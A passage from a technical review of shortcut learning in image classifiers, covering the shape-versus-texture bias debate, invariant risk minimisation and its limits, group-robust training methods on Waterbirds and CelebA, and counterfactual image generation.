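| ResNet50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a recent CNN) | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. The two ResNet50 rows are their best evidence that training matters, because retained accuracy rises from 28% to 62% with the same architecture. Training isn't the whole explanation, though, since EfficientNet kept only 24%.

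The comparison between columns is weaker than the comparison between rows. By the paper's own measurements, a filter with nearly the same settings left about 52% of an image's texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of its shape. A network could therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle just because it does more damage. The 3 × 3 shuffle is too mild to show whether a network uses global shape, since people kept 97% of their accuracy on it.

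Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the two kinds of damage on one scale. They described each image by a fixed set of wavelet measurements, which record patterns of light and dark at several sizes. They then found the combinations of measurements that best separate the 16 categories in the undamaged images, and calculated

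J = (spread between categories) / (spread within categories)

damage = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images).

Jiang and colleagues tested five CNNs and found that, at equal levels of damage, all five lost more accuracy when blur weakened the texture than when warping distorted the shape. They infer that CNNs rely more on texture after all.

Jiang and colleagues also changed the transformations, using blur in place of the edge-preserving filter and warping in place of shuffled pieces, and this change may have reversed the result rather than the matching. Before any matching, at one representative setting of each transformation, four of the five CNNs lost more accuracy to blur than to warping. ResNet50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy after blurring and 72% after warping. Blur also softens contours, and it reduced one of their two measures of shape to 57% of its original value.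 Some of the accuracy loss that they attribute to texture could therefore come from a loss of local shape.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often can't identify the textures in the original cue-conflict images. They asked 88 participants to name shapes and textures and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but 0.29 for textures. They also pointed out that the usual score doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

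Kim and colleagues instead use 6,000 images from 20 categories, half with a distinctive shape and half with a distinctive texture. Each image presents one cue, and a network scores 1/r if it ranks the correct label r-th among all the ImageNet categories. On this test, texture accounts for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score, whereas the cue-conflict images give a texture preference of 0.77. The lower figure depends partly on the choice of categories, and it measures how well the network recognises each cue separately. A network could recognise both cues equally well and still classify by texture when the two conflict.

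### Experiments with squares and circles

Kayyam answers Burgert and colleagues by defending the architectural explanation. Kayyam argues that both sides used flawed images, because cue conflict spreads texture over the background and suppression never removes a cue completely. Kayyam prefers a design from Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), who filled object silhouettes with surface texture, and applies it to much simpler pictures. Each is 28 × 28 pixels and contains either a striped square or a dotted circle, with size and position varied at random. In the 5,000 training images, shape or texture alone is enough to classify every example, so the loss doesn't favour one over the other.

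The test has four conditions: the original pairing, the reversed pairing (a dotted square, for example), texture alone across the whole image, and shape without its texture. Kayyam trained four networks from scratch, without altered copies of the images: a CNN, a "sparse" CNN that allows only some of its units to be active at once, a vision transformer, and a fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP). The results are averages of ten runs.

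Every network was almost perfectly accurate on the original pairing. With the pairing reversed, accuracy by shape collapsed because the predictions followed texture. The networks were also more accurate with texture alone than with shape alone. The sparse CNN relied on shape more than the ordinary CNN did, which Kayyam takes as proof that a change in structure can alter the preference for texture. But this advantage disappeared on textured versions of MNIST and of Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing images.

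The main strength of this experiment is that all the networks learned from the same images under the same procedure. Burgert and colleagues, by contrast, trained only the standard ResNet50 themselves and downloaded the other networks already trained, so differences between those architectures may come from their training recipes. They acknowledge that some recipes alter images in ways that resemble the tests. For example, one blanks out squares of the image during training, which may prepare a network for shuffled pieces.

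Kayyam's experiment is well controlled but small, and two kinds of tiny object can't establish what CNNs do with photographs. The shapes may also be harder to tell apart than the textures. A square and the largest circle that fits inside it differ only at the corners, about 21% of the square's area, whereas stripes and dots differ throughout. The MLP is also a problem for the argument, because it has neither small filters nor pooling, so a preference for texture in an MLP must have some other cause.

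The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. In the abstract of *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, Kayyam argues that supposed evidence of shape bias usually reflects local fragments of contour, without the relations between them. Burgert and colleagues also found that networks depend on local shape. Small filters would favour short pieces of contour as well as texture, so Burgert and colleagues' result counts against a bias towards texture more than against a bias towards local evidence.

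In *Teaching deep networks to see shape*, Jarvers and Neumann (2024) had used similar pictures to test whether networks are unable to learn shape or prefer other cues. In one dataset, the first class contained horizontal rectangles in red or blue, and the second contained vertical rectangles in green or magenta. Two CNNs and two transformers of standard size learned the colours and ignored the orientation. They performed at chance on grey rectangles and followed colour almost every time the two cues conflicted.

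Jarvers and Neumann then trained networks on grey shapes alone. Their small CNNs reached nearly 100% accuracy, though some other networks failed to learn the task. The ordinary small CNN could therefore use shape but hardly did so when colour was available. Jarvers and Neumann attribute this to the way gradient descent combines updates from many images. A change that improves the output for one red rectangle also improves it for other red rectangles, which belong to the same class, so their updates reinforce one another. In networks sensitive to shape, images whose updates reinforced one another did not tend to share a class.

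Architecture still made a difference. In one of their CNNs, neighbouring positions in each feature map compete, which suppresses activity in uniform areas. This network followed shape 68.6% of the time when colour and shape conflicted in the rectangles, but 34.4% of the time when stripes and shape conflicted. Like the results from Kayyam's sparse CNN, these results support a weaker claim than that convolution is to blame: architecture can shift the balance between cues, but the shift may not carry over from one set of images to another.

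### Planted shortcuts across architectures

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, found that CNNs were less prone to shortcut learning than the other networks they tested, the opposite of what we would expect if convolution caused it in general. They placed a white patch of 4 × 4 pixels in each training image from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, at a position that gave away the class. All the networks were nearly perfect on test images with the patch. Without it, vision transformers lost the most accuracy, followed by MLPs and then CNNs.

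This ranking may hold only for shortcuts based on position, which shared filters and pooling make harder to use. The pooling that Kayyam blames for the neglect of shape may therefore have protected the CNNs here. A later version, *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)* (Suhail, Goel and Sethi, 2026), added shortcuts based on intensity. Transformers without positional encodings, the signals that mark where each piece of the image came from, almost entirely ignored the real content of the images.

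Suhail and Sethi also found that larger steps in gradient descent increased reliance on the patch, whereas Barsbey and colleagues reported the opposite effect. Barsbey and colleagues' explanation requires examples where the shortcut fails, and there are none when the patch always indicates the correct class.

The ranking can change when texture is the shortcut. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, drew handwritten digits in textures that matched their class. When the match was perfect from the start of training, a small CNN recognised 3.2% of digits drawn in the wrong texture, and a small attention network recognised 48.0%. In a simpler task with four shapes and four textures, both kinds of network failed, with the CNN following texture in 88% of conflicts and a small vision transformer in 94%.

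The training data had a larger effect than this difference between architectures. When Park and colleagues began training with textures unrelated to shape, the same CNN classified 81% of the conflicting images by shape, up from 6%. This effect may not last if the network later trains on predictive textures. In a test with textures laid over CIFAR-10 photographs, networks trained first on nearly uninformative textures and then on strongly predictive ones. They followed texture in 83% of conflicts after one pass through the new data, and in all of them after 48 passes. This result fits the earlier finding that an added pixel can displace what a CNN has already learned.

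### Which cue is the right evidence

A preference for texture is a fault only if texture is the wrong evidence. By definition, texture is a causal feature if changing it alone would change the correct label. In the cue-conflict experiment, people nearly always named the shape for the 16 categories tested, so changing the texture would rarely change the label a person gives, unless the silhouette icons strongly influenced the answers.

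Other labels depend on texture. Hermann and colleagues point out that many dog breeds have similar shapes, so a network must use details such as the coat to distinguish them. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) compared an ordinary CNN with one whose filters read pixels spaced further apart, a change that earlier work had linked to greater use of shape. The second network was better at sketches (57.6% against 54.5%) but much worse at dog breeds (45.0% against 71.5%).

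They then spaced out only the pooling operations of the ordinary network, kept its filters fixed and retrained the final layer. Accuracy rose by 1.7 percentage points on traffic signs and fell by 12.8 on dog breeds. It also fell slightly on sketches, which a simple shift towards shape wouldn't explain. The filters were trained with ordinary pooling, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from disrupting the network.

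Burgert and colleagues found similar differences between fields when they trained the same ResNet50 architecture on other kinds of images. Weakening texture did the most harm to classifiers of aerial and satellite images, where a label such as "residential area" describes a repeating pattern. Removing colour did the most harm to classifiers of medical images, including those of skin and tissue. They connect this with the use of colour in diagnosis, but their test can't confirm that explanation, because a classifier that relied on colour differences between laboratories would also lose accuracy on greyscale images.

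Shape can also be a shortcut. The metal token in the pneumonia X-rays and the chest tube in images of collapsed lungs both have distinctive outlines. A network that preferred shape as strongly as people do could still rely on either one instead of the lungs.

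## Statistical correction with environments and groups

Whether a classifier should use shape, texture or colour depends on what the label means, and developers can rarely list every right and wrong cue in advance. Statistical correction uses the data to identify which cues to rely on. It assumes that a cause keeps the same relation to its effect when other conditions change, whereas a spurious correlation tends to shift. For example, hospitals place metal tokens differently on chest X-rays, but pneumonia clouds the lungs at every hospital. Differences between hospitals, cameras or countries can therefore substitute for experiments.

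### Testing every set of variables

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a procedure called invariant causal prediction. It takes a table of measured variables, an outcome Y and data from several environments. The environments may differ in any way that leaves the mechanism producing Y untouched. The distribution of Y given all its direct causes is then the same in every environment. The procedure has three steps:

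1. For every subset of the variables, test whether Y depends on that subset in the same way in all environments.
2. Discard the subsets that fail.
3. Report as causes only the variables that belong to every remaining subset.

If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the true set of causes passes with a probability of at least 95%. When it passes, every reported variable is a cause, because the procedure reports only variables that belong to every passing subset. This rule makes the procedure cautious. With a single environment, even the empty subset passes, so the procedure reports no variables.

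Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with three variables:

X₁ ← noise with variance σ²

Y ← X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ ← Y + noise with variance 1

X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect of Y. Suppose σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in another. The best linear prediction of Y from both variables gives X₁ and X₂ weights of 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. The weight for predicting from X₂ alone also differs between environments. Only the prediction from X₁ alone has the same weight, 1, in both.

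Invariant causal prediction would nevertheless reject X₁ here, because it also requires the prediction errors to have the same distribution in every environment, and their variance doubles. Images pose a greater difficulty because their variables are pixels, and no single pixel causes the label "cow". A network has to construct suitable variables before anyone can test them. Peters and colleagues did not face this problem when they applied the procedure to gene-knockout experiments, in which each variable is the activity of a known gene.

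### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to do both jobs at once. They divide the network into a representation Φ, which turns an image into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. With Rₑ for the average loss in environment e, the objective is

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w.

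The objective has two levels because checking the condition for a representation requires a separate minimisation in each environment. For cross-entropy and squared error, the condition means that the average label given the features must be the same in every environment where those features occur.

In Colored MNIST, the best classifier that uses only colour should be 80% confident in the first training environment and 90% confident in the second, so no single colour-only classifier is best in both. Shape is equally reliable in the two environments, so one shape-only classifier is best in both, and the condition therefore allows shape but excludes colour.

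The two-level problem is hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. They let Φ output the score itself and fix w as the number 1. If 1 is the best multiplier in an environment, then scaling all the scores slightly up or down cannot lower the loss there, and the slope of the loss with respect to w is zero. The practical objective, IRMv1, penalises any other slope:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ] over Φ.

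The colour classifier that does best on the pooled data has a confidence of 85% and a score of ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. Its slope is the score times the difference between its confidence and the actual rate of agreement. The slope is 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.80) = 0.087 in the first environment, where the classifier is overconfident, and −0.087 in the second, where it is underconfident. The best shape classifier has a slope of zero in both. Summed over the two environments, the colour classifier's loss is 0.28 lower than the shape classifier's, but its penalty is 0.015λ. The shape classifier therefore has the lower objective value once λ exceeds about 19.

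The original experiment gave these accuracies, averaged over ten runs:

| | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant classifier | 75% | 75% |

IRM performed almost as well as the network that had no colour information. However, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings using accuracy in the test environment, and chose those for ordinary training arbitrarily. IRM's result shows that the penalty can lead a network to use shape, but not that a developer without test data would have found the right settings.

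Whether invariance identifies causes also depends on which environments are available. Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor is invariant across all valid interventions if and only if it uses just the direct causes of Y. A few hospitals cover only a small part of that range of interventions. If they all treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes in the same way, a classifier that relies on the tube can be invariant across them.

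### How many environments are enough

Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee only for linear representations, so it does not cover deep networks, which are non-linear. It also requires the number of environments to grow with the size of the representation.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) examines how IRM behaves when there are few environments. In its model, invariant features have a fixed relation to the label, while dₑ environmental features have a relation that varies across environments. Each image is a mixture of both kinds, and the data from each of the E environments is unlimited. If the mixing is linear and E is greater than dₑ, the solution to IRM uses only the invariant features. If E is at most dₑ and the environments are not redundant, the best solution also uses environmental features.

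A small example shows why. Two environmental features each have a variance of 1. For the positive label, they average 2 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 2 in the second, with the signs reversed for the negative label. Each feature's relation to the label changes, but their sum averages 3 for the positive label in both environments and has the same spread. A classifier that uses the sum satisfies IRM's condition and gains accuracy. In a new environment where the averages for the positive label are −1 and −2, the sum indicates the wrong label. A third training environment would usually expose the coincidence, but photographs can differ in far more ways than a dataset has environments.

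The non-linear result is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a classifier that follows the invariant rule near the training environments and the ordinary rule everywhere else. Under their theorem, with 100 environmental features, this classifier can depart from the invariant rule on as few as four in a million training images, so the penalty barely changes. In an environment far enough from the training environments, it follows the ordinary rule on almost every image. If the correlations are also strongly reversed there, nearly all its answers are wrong.

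This proof shows that such a classifier exists and that the objective cannot reliably exclude it, but not whether gradient descent would find one. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, so the representation can be used to identify which environment an image came from. They also prove a more favourable result for the ideal, two-level objective. If images and labels have finitely many possible values and the environments vary according to a sufficiently smooth formula, almost any two distinct environments are enough to determine which predictors are invariant across all the environments. The formula is simple in Colored MNIST, where only the reliability of colour changes, but nobody has a comparable formula for the differences between hospitals.

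Kamath and colleagues' own objection concerns the gap between the ideal objective and the practical one. They reduced Colored MNIST to two yes-or-no inputs, shape and colour. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time. Colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% at test. The loss is half the squared difference between the output and a label of +1 or −1. The table gives the optimal outputs, where 1 means full confidence in the label indicated by shape. The last column gives the outputs that IRMv1 approaches as λ becomes very large.

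| | Ordinary training | Ideal IRM | Practical IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output when colour agrees with shape | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Output when colour conflicts with shape | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Loss at test | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The classifier trained with the practical objective relies on colour even more than the one trained ordinarily. The objective's penalty measures only whether scaling all the outputs together would help, so overconfidence on one kind of image can cancel underconfidence on another. Adding more environments of the same type would not correct this. However, only confidence is affected. All three classifiers follow shape when it conflicts with colour, so all three are right 90% of the time at test.

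When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on the corresponding images, IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training, and on the original Colored MNIST it had a clearly lower test loss. They also found that in finite datasets, chance variation between samples may prevent any useful predictor from satisfying the condition exactly. A very large λ can then push every output to zero. They know of no principled way to choose λ.

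### Attempts at repair

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes a "reciprocal twin" of IRM. IRM requires the average label for a given output to be the same across environments, while the twin requires the average output for a given label to be the same. On one variant of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 had a test loss of 0.69 under both optimisation procedures tried, which is the loss of a classifier that assigns every image a probability of 50%. The twin had a loss of 0.64 to 0.66, compared with 0.58 for a reference model that had the right features. On a second variant, the test losses were 0.73 for ordinary training, 0.47 to 0.69 for IRMv1, 0.29 to 0.40 for the twin and 0.24 for the reference model.

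The twin's advantage may depend on how the dataset was built. Arjovsky and colleagues had noted that matching outputs for each label can work on Colored MNIST because the mix of digits is the same in every environment, and that it would fail if the mix differed between environments.

Other researchers have tried to close the non-linear gap, as in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), or have combined IRM with Bayesian methods and limits on how much information the representation carries. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) applies the principle to learning without labels, but does not resolve the dispute about labelled images. Rosenfeld and colleagues had already extended their objections to several close relatives of IRM, including one that penalises differences in loss between environments. The practical case for these methods is no stronger, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz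 found that well-tuned ordinary training matched them.

### Giving rare groups more weight

A developer who already knows the shortcut can use group methods, which rely on more specific information than environments provide. These methods sort the images by label and shortcut value, so waterbirds on land form one group and waterbirds on water another.

Colored MNIST illustrates the advantage of weighting groups rather than environments. In any mixture of its two training environments, colour agrees with the label between 80% and 90% of the time. Giving equal weight to the four combinations of label and colour lowers the agreement to 50%, so colour carries no information about the label.

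Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced the Waterbirds benchmark and the blond-hair task on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In the validation and test sets of Waterbirds, unlike the training set, each type of bird appears equally often on land and water. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images and CelebA has 162,770:

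| Waterbirds group | Training images | CelebA group | Share of training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | Woman, not blond | 44% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | Man, not blond | 41% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | Woman, blond | 14% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | Man, blond | 1% (1,387 images) |

Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

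minimise max over groups g of R_g(f).

The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group. At each training step, it draws an example and multiplies the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows with the loss. It rescales the weights to sum to 1, then updates the network by gradient descent with a step size proportional to the group's weight. Groups with high losses therefore have a growing influence on training.

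Group DRO did little by itself on CelebA. A large network can fit every training image, including all the blond men, so the worst group's training loss is almost zero whatever the objective. With standard settings, Group DRO and ordinary training both had a test accuracy of 41.1% on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues then made the penalty on large weights a thousand times stronger, so that the network could no longer memorise every image. Group DRO rose to 86.7%, while ordinary training fell to 37.8% because it gave up accuracy on the rare group to fit the common ones.

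After a wider search over settings, Group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group and 88.9% on the worst CelebA group, compared with 63.7% and 47.8% for ordinary training. Drawing equally often from every group achieved most of this gain without the worst-group objective, reaching 88.0% and 83.3%.

The groups do not have to be exact for the correction to help. In another CelebA test, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes such as glasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, about eight points lower than with the correct groups but still twice as high as with ordinary training.

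### Finding the exceptions from the network's errors

Labelling the shortcut in every training image is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid this by using a first network's mistakes to find the exceptions:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop before it can memorise the training images.
2. Collect the training images that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second network on all the images, with each misclassified one repeated many times.

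On Waterbirds, the collected errors included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. Waterbirds on land made up 19.1% of the errors, compared with 1.2% of the training set. The second network's worst-group accuracy was 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA.

Waterbirds on water, where the shortcut works, were also overrepresented among the errors, probably because waterbirds are the rarer class. When Liu and colleagues removed them from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%. Part of the method's success therefore comes from correcting an imbalance between the labels.

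The method also needs group labels in the validation set, to decide when to stop training the first network and how many times to repeat the images it misclassified. When Liu and colleagues chose these settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy dropped to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, below that of their ordinary networks, which they had tuned for the worst group. But a small labelled set can be enough. With 119 validation images, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 86.9%.

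### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, left almost the whole network as ordinary training had made it. Their method, deep feature reweighting, keeps the features that reach the last layer and replaces only the weights that turn them into class scores:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on all the training images.
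2. Discard the last layer.
3. Take a small set of images in which all groups are equally large, and compute the features of each one.
4. Fit a new last layer to these features, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero.

For the third step, they used a balanced part of the validation set. They repeated the fit on ten random selections and averaged the weights. The table compares worst-group accuracies from the three papers. It gives ranges for ordinary training because the papers' baselines differ.

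| | Images that need group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 63.7–74.9% | 46.9–47.8% |
| Equal sampling of groups | Training and validation | 88.0% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Last-layer refitting | Validation | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because the baselines for Waterbirds alone differ by 11 points. Last-layer refitting also trains on validation images, which probably include more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the 56 in the training set.

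These scores date from 2019 to 2022, come from ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet, and now serve as baselines for newer methods. Waterbirds has little room left for improvement. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on data where bird and background were unrelated, and it reached 91.9%, so the best methods had already removed nearly all the harm done by the correlation. Later work has focused on methods that need less information about groups. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, refits the classifier on a separate part of the training data and reports results that compare well with Group DRO and Just Train Twice.

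### What the network had already learned

A new last layer can only combine features the network has already learned. Since refitting that layer works, the original network must have learned features for recognising birds but given them too little weight.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by replacing the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained on the standard Waterbirds images scored 73.8% on the worst group with ordinary backgrounds and 93.7% on grey ones. Another network, trained without any exceptions, scored 38.4% with ordinary backgrounds but 94% on grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. They also report a follow-up study by Izmailov and colleagues, which found that ordinary training produced features about as good as those from Group DRO.

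Pretraining might explain these results, since ImageNet contains many birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained smaller networks on pairs of pictures, one above the other. The top picture was an easy shortcut, a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom picture determined the label and was harder to classify. When the shortcut was right in 95% or 99% of the training images, a refitted last layer recovered the bottom picture's class almost as well as a network trained without the shortcut. When the shortcut was always right, the networks scored 0% on the worst group before refitting. Refitting still worked well if the bottom pictures were digits or clothes, but not if they were photographs of cars and trucks.

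A similar interpretation could apply to the pixel experiments of Malhotra and colleagues. Their networks failed without the planted pixel, but the experiments measured only the final answers, so some of the networks may still have contained features for recognising the objects.

Refitting only the last layer works less well against texture bias. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, using pictures repainted in random styles. The network's share of shape choices on cue-conflict images rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on the repainted pictures gave 81.4%. Reweighting existing features therefore produced only part of the increase.

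Useful information can also disappear before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, refit the classifier on features selected from all layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that shape was easier to read from ResNet-50's last feature maps before the network averaged them.

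## Generating counterfactual images and adding causal modules to the network

Group methods and last-layer refitting need at least a few images in which the shortcut fails. If every waterbird in a dataset is on water, no reweighting can show whether the bird or the water determines the label. Some researchers therefore argue that the designer should supply the missing information as causal assumptions, either by generating images that break the correlation or by adding a network component meant to separate causes from mere correlations.

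### Recombining shape, texture and background

Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, assume that three separate mechanisms produce a picture of an object. Each is a neural network that takes random noise and a class label. The shape network outputs a mask m, with values near 1 on the object and near 0 elsewhere. The texture network outputs a foreground f, and the background network outputs a scene b. A fixed rule combines them at every pixel:

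image = m · f + (1 − m) · b.

During training on ImageNet, all three networks receive the same noise and label, and their combined picture has to match the one that an existing image generator, BigGAN, makes from the same input. The mask could still cover the whole picture, leaving the texture network to produce all of it, so further losses keep the mechanisms separate. They require the mask to cover some but not all of the picture, the texture to resemble a grid of patches cut from the object, and the background to contain nothing that a pretrained detector of prominent objects would pick out. When Sauer and Geiger removed the texture loss or the background loss, the pictures scored higher on a standard measure of quality, but the mask collapsed.

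After training, they give each mechanism its own randomly chosen label. The result might be an ostrich shape with a strawberry texture on a diving background. Because the three labels are independent, texture and background carry no information about shape and don't help a classifier learn to predict the shape's label.

They tested this on three variants of MNIST in which each digit has its own colour or texture in the training images. Colours and textures are random in the test images, so only shape indicates the label. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

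| Test accuracy | Coloured digits | Coloured digits and backgrounds | Textured digits and backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| With generated images, not recombined | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| IRM, two environments | 59.8% | 67.7% | 11.3% |
| IRM, five environments | – | 78.9% | 76.8% |
| With recombined images | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

The second row is a control that shows extra images alone don't explain the gain. The comparison with IRM is less fair because Sauer and Geiger specified that shape determines the label, whereas IRM had to infer the stable cue from differences between environments.

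The effects on ImageNet were smaller. Sauer and Geiger trained a ResNet-50 with three output heads, one each for shape, texture and background labels. The shape head followed shape on 54.8% of cue-conflict images, compared with 21.4% for an ordinary network. Averaging the three heads, including the background head, gave an accuracy of 74.0% on ImageNet, down from 76.1%.

They also tested the networks on objects from nine broad categories, placed on new backgrounds. The ordinary network was 86.2% accurate when the background was typical of the object's class and 78.9% when it was random. Training with recombined images changed these figures to 83.4% and 80.1%. The gap shrank by 4 percentage points, but 2.8 of those came from lower accuracy on typical backgrounds.

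Giving the texture network a different label is an intervention on the generator, because it changes one mechanism and leaves the others alone. Whether it matches an intervention on the objects in real photographs depends on the designer's assumptions. Sauer and Geiger acknowledge that they assume the causal structure is known, and that a clean division into object and background doesn't suit crowded scenes or medical images. The mechanisms can also retain correlations from the underlying photographs. For a bird high in the sky, for example, the texture network still produces large areas of sky, which would then appear on any shape given that texture.

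### Painting new backgrounds around real objects

Newer methods often edit real photographs. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) describes a rapid shift towards diffusion models, which turn noise into an image in many small steps, and towards the related technique of flow matching. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) reports that its method, in which a teacher such as a person judges the edited images, still works when the data contain no exceptions to the correlation.

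Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, changed only the background. On Waterbirds, their procedure has five steps:

1. Find the bird with a text-guided detector and outline it with a segmentation model.
2. Use the image generator FLUX.1-Fill to paint four new backgrounds around it: an ocean, a lake, a mountain landscape and a forest.
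3. Paste the original bird back into each picture.
4. Train a network to give two versions of the same bird similar features.
5. Fine-tune the network to classify birds, first with equal weight for every group and then with Group DRO.

The fourth step uses a contrastive loss. If one version has the features z and its partner has z⁺, the loss is

−log [ exp(sim(z, z⁺)/0.2) / Σ exp(sim(z, z′)/0.2) ],

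where sim measures the similarity of two feature vectors and the sum runs over all the other images in the batch, including the partner. The network lowers this loss by making the partners more alike than unrelated images. Since their backgrounds differ, the bird is the most reliable thing to match.

Adding the generated images expands the training set from 4,756 photographs to 23,780 images. The share of waterbirds on water falls from 95% to 59% if each generated image is counted by its new background. The paper's tally seems to count generated images by their original background, although according to its text, Group DRO used the new one.

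Yadav and colleagues tested two other tasks. In MetaShift, the training photographs show cats indoors and dogs outdoors, while the test photographs show both on shelves. In their version of NICO++, the network must distinguish foxes from wolves in autumn scenes and dim light, conditions that never occur in training. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
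| Ordinary training | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| Group DRO | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
| Last-layer refitting | 92.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% |
| Generative randomisation | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

The advantage over last-layer refitting is clear only on MetaShift. But an earlier method that recombines parts of existing photographs reached 78.3% there, and the difference of 3.4 points is only seven to nine test photographs. On Waterbirds, leaving out the contrastive step lowered accuracy to 89.6%, below Group DRO without any generated images. The new backgrounds therefore helped little as extra training examples, and the benefit came from requiring the network to treat different versions of a bird alike.

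Image generators and detectors are themselves trained on data that contains correlations. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) points out that some methods change a person's gender when asked to change only the hair colour. On CelebA, where blond men are rare, an edit that turns a dark-haired man into a blond woman adds to a common group instead of the rare one. Yadav and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the original object, but they discard images in which the detector can't find it. In NICO++, about 10% of the expected fox images and 22% of the wolf images are missing from the final training set, so the detector's failures changed the balance between the classes.

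### Signs of causal direction in photographs

The case for changing the network draws on evidence that collections of photographs contain signs of cause and effect. *Discovering Causal Signals in Images* (Lopez-Paz, Nishihara et al., 2016) defines causation between objects by what else would disappear if one were removed from the scene. Removing a car would also remove its wheels, but removing the wheels would leave the car, so under this definition the car causes the presence of the wheels.

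Correlation is symmetric, so it cannot reveal such a direction, but other statistics sometimes can. Suppose y = x + noise, where x and the noise are independent and each is equally likely to take any value in a limited range. The spread of y is then the same for every x, but the spread of x is narrower for extreme values of y. Lopez-Paz and colleagues trained a small network to recognise such asymmetries in artificial scatterplots. It identified the correct direction in 79% of 100 real pairs of causes and effects.

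They then applied it to 99,309 photographs, comparing 512 features from a CNN with the scores for 20 object categories. For each category, they selected the 1% of features that looked most like causes of the object and the 1% that looked most like effects. When they blacked out the object, the apparent effects changed more than the apparent causes in all 20 categories. This fits the idea that the effects of an object's presence are often its own parts. When they selected the top 20% instead of the top 1%, the pattern held in 16 categories.

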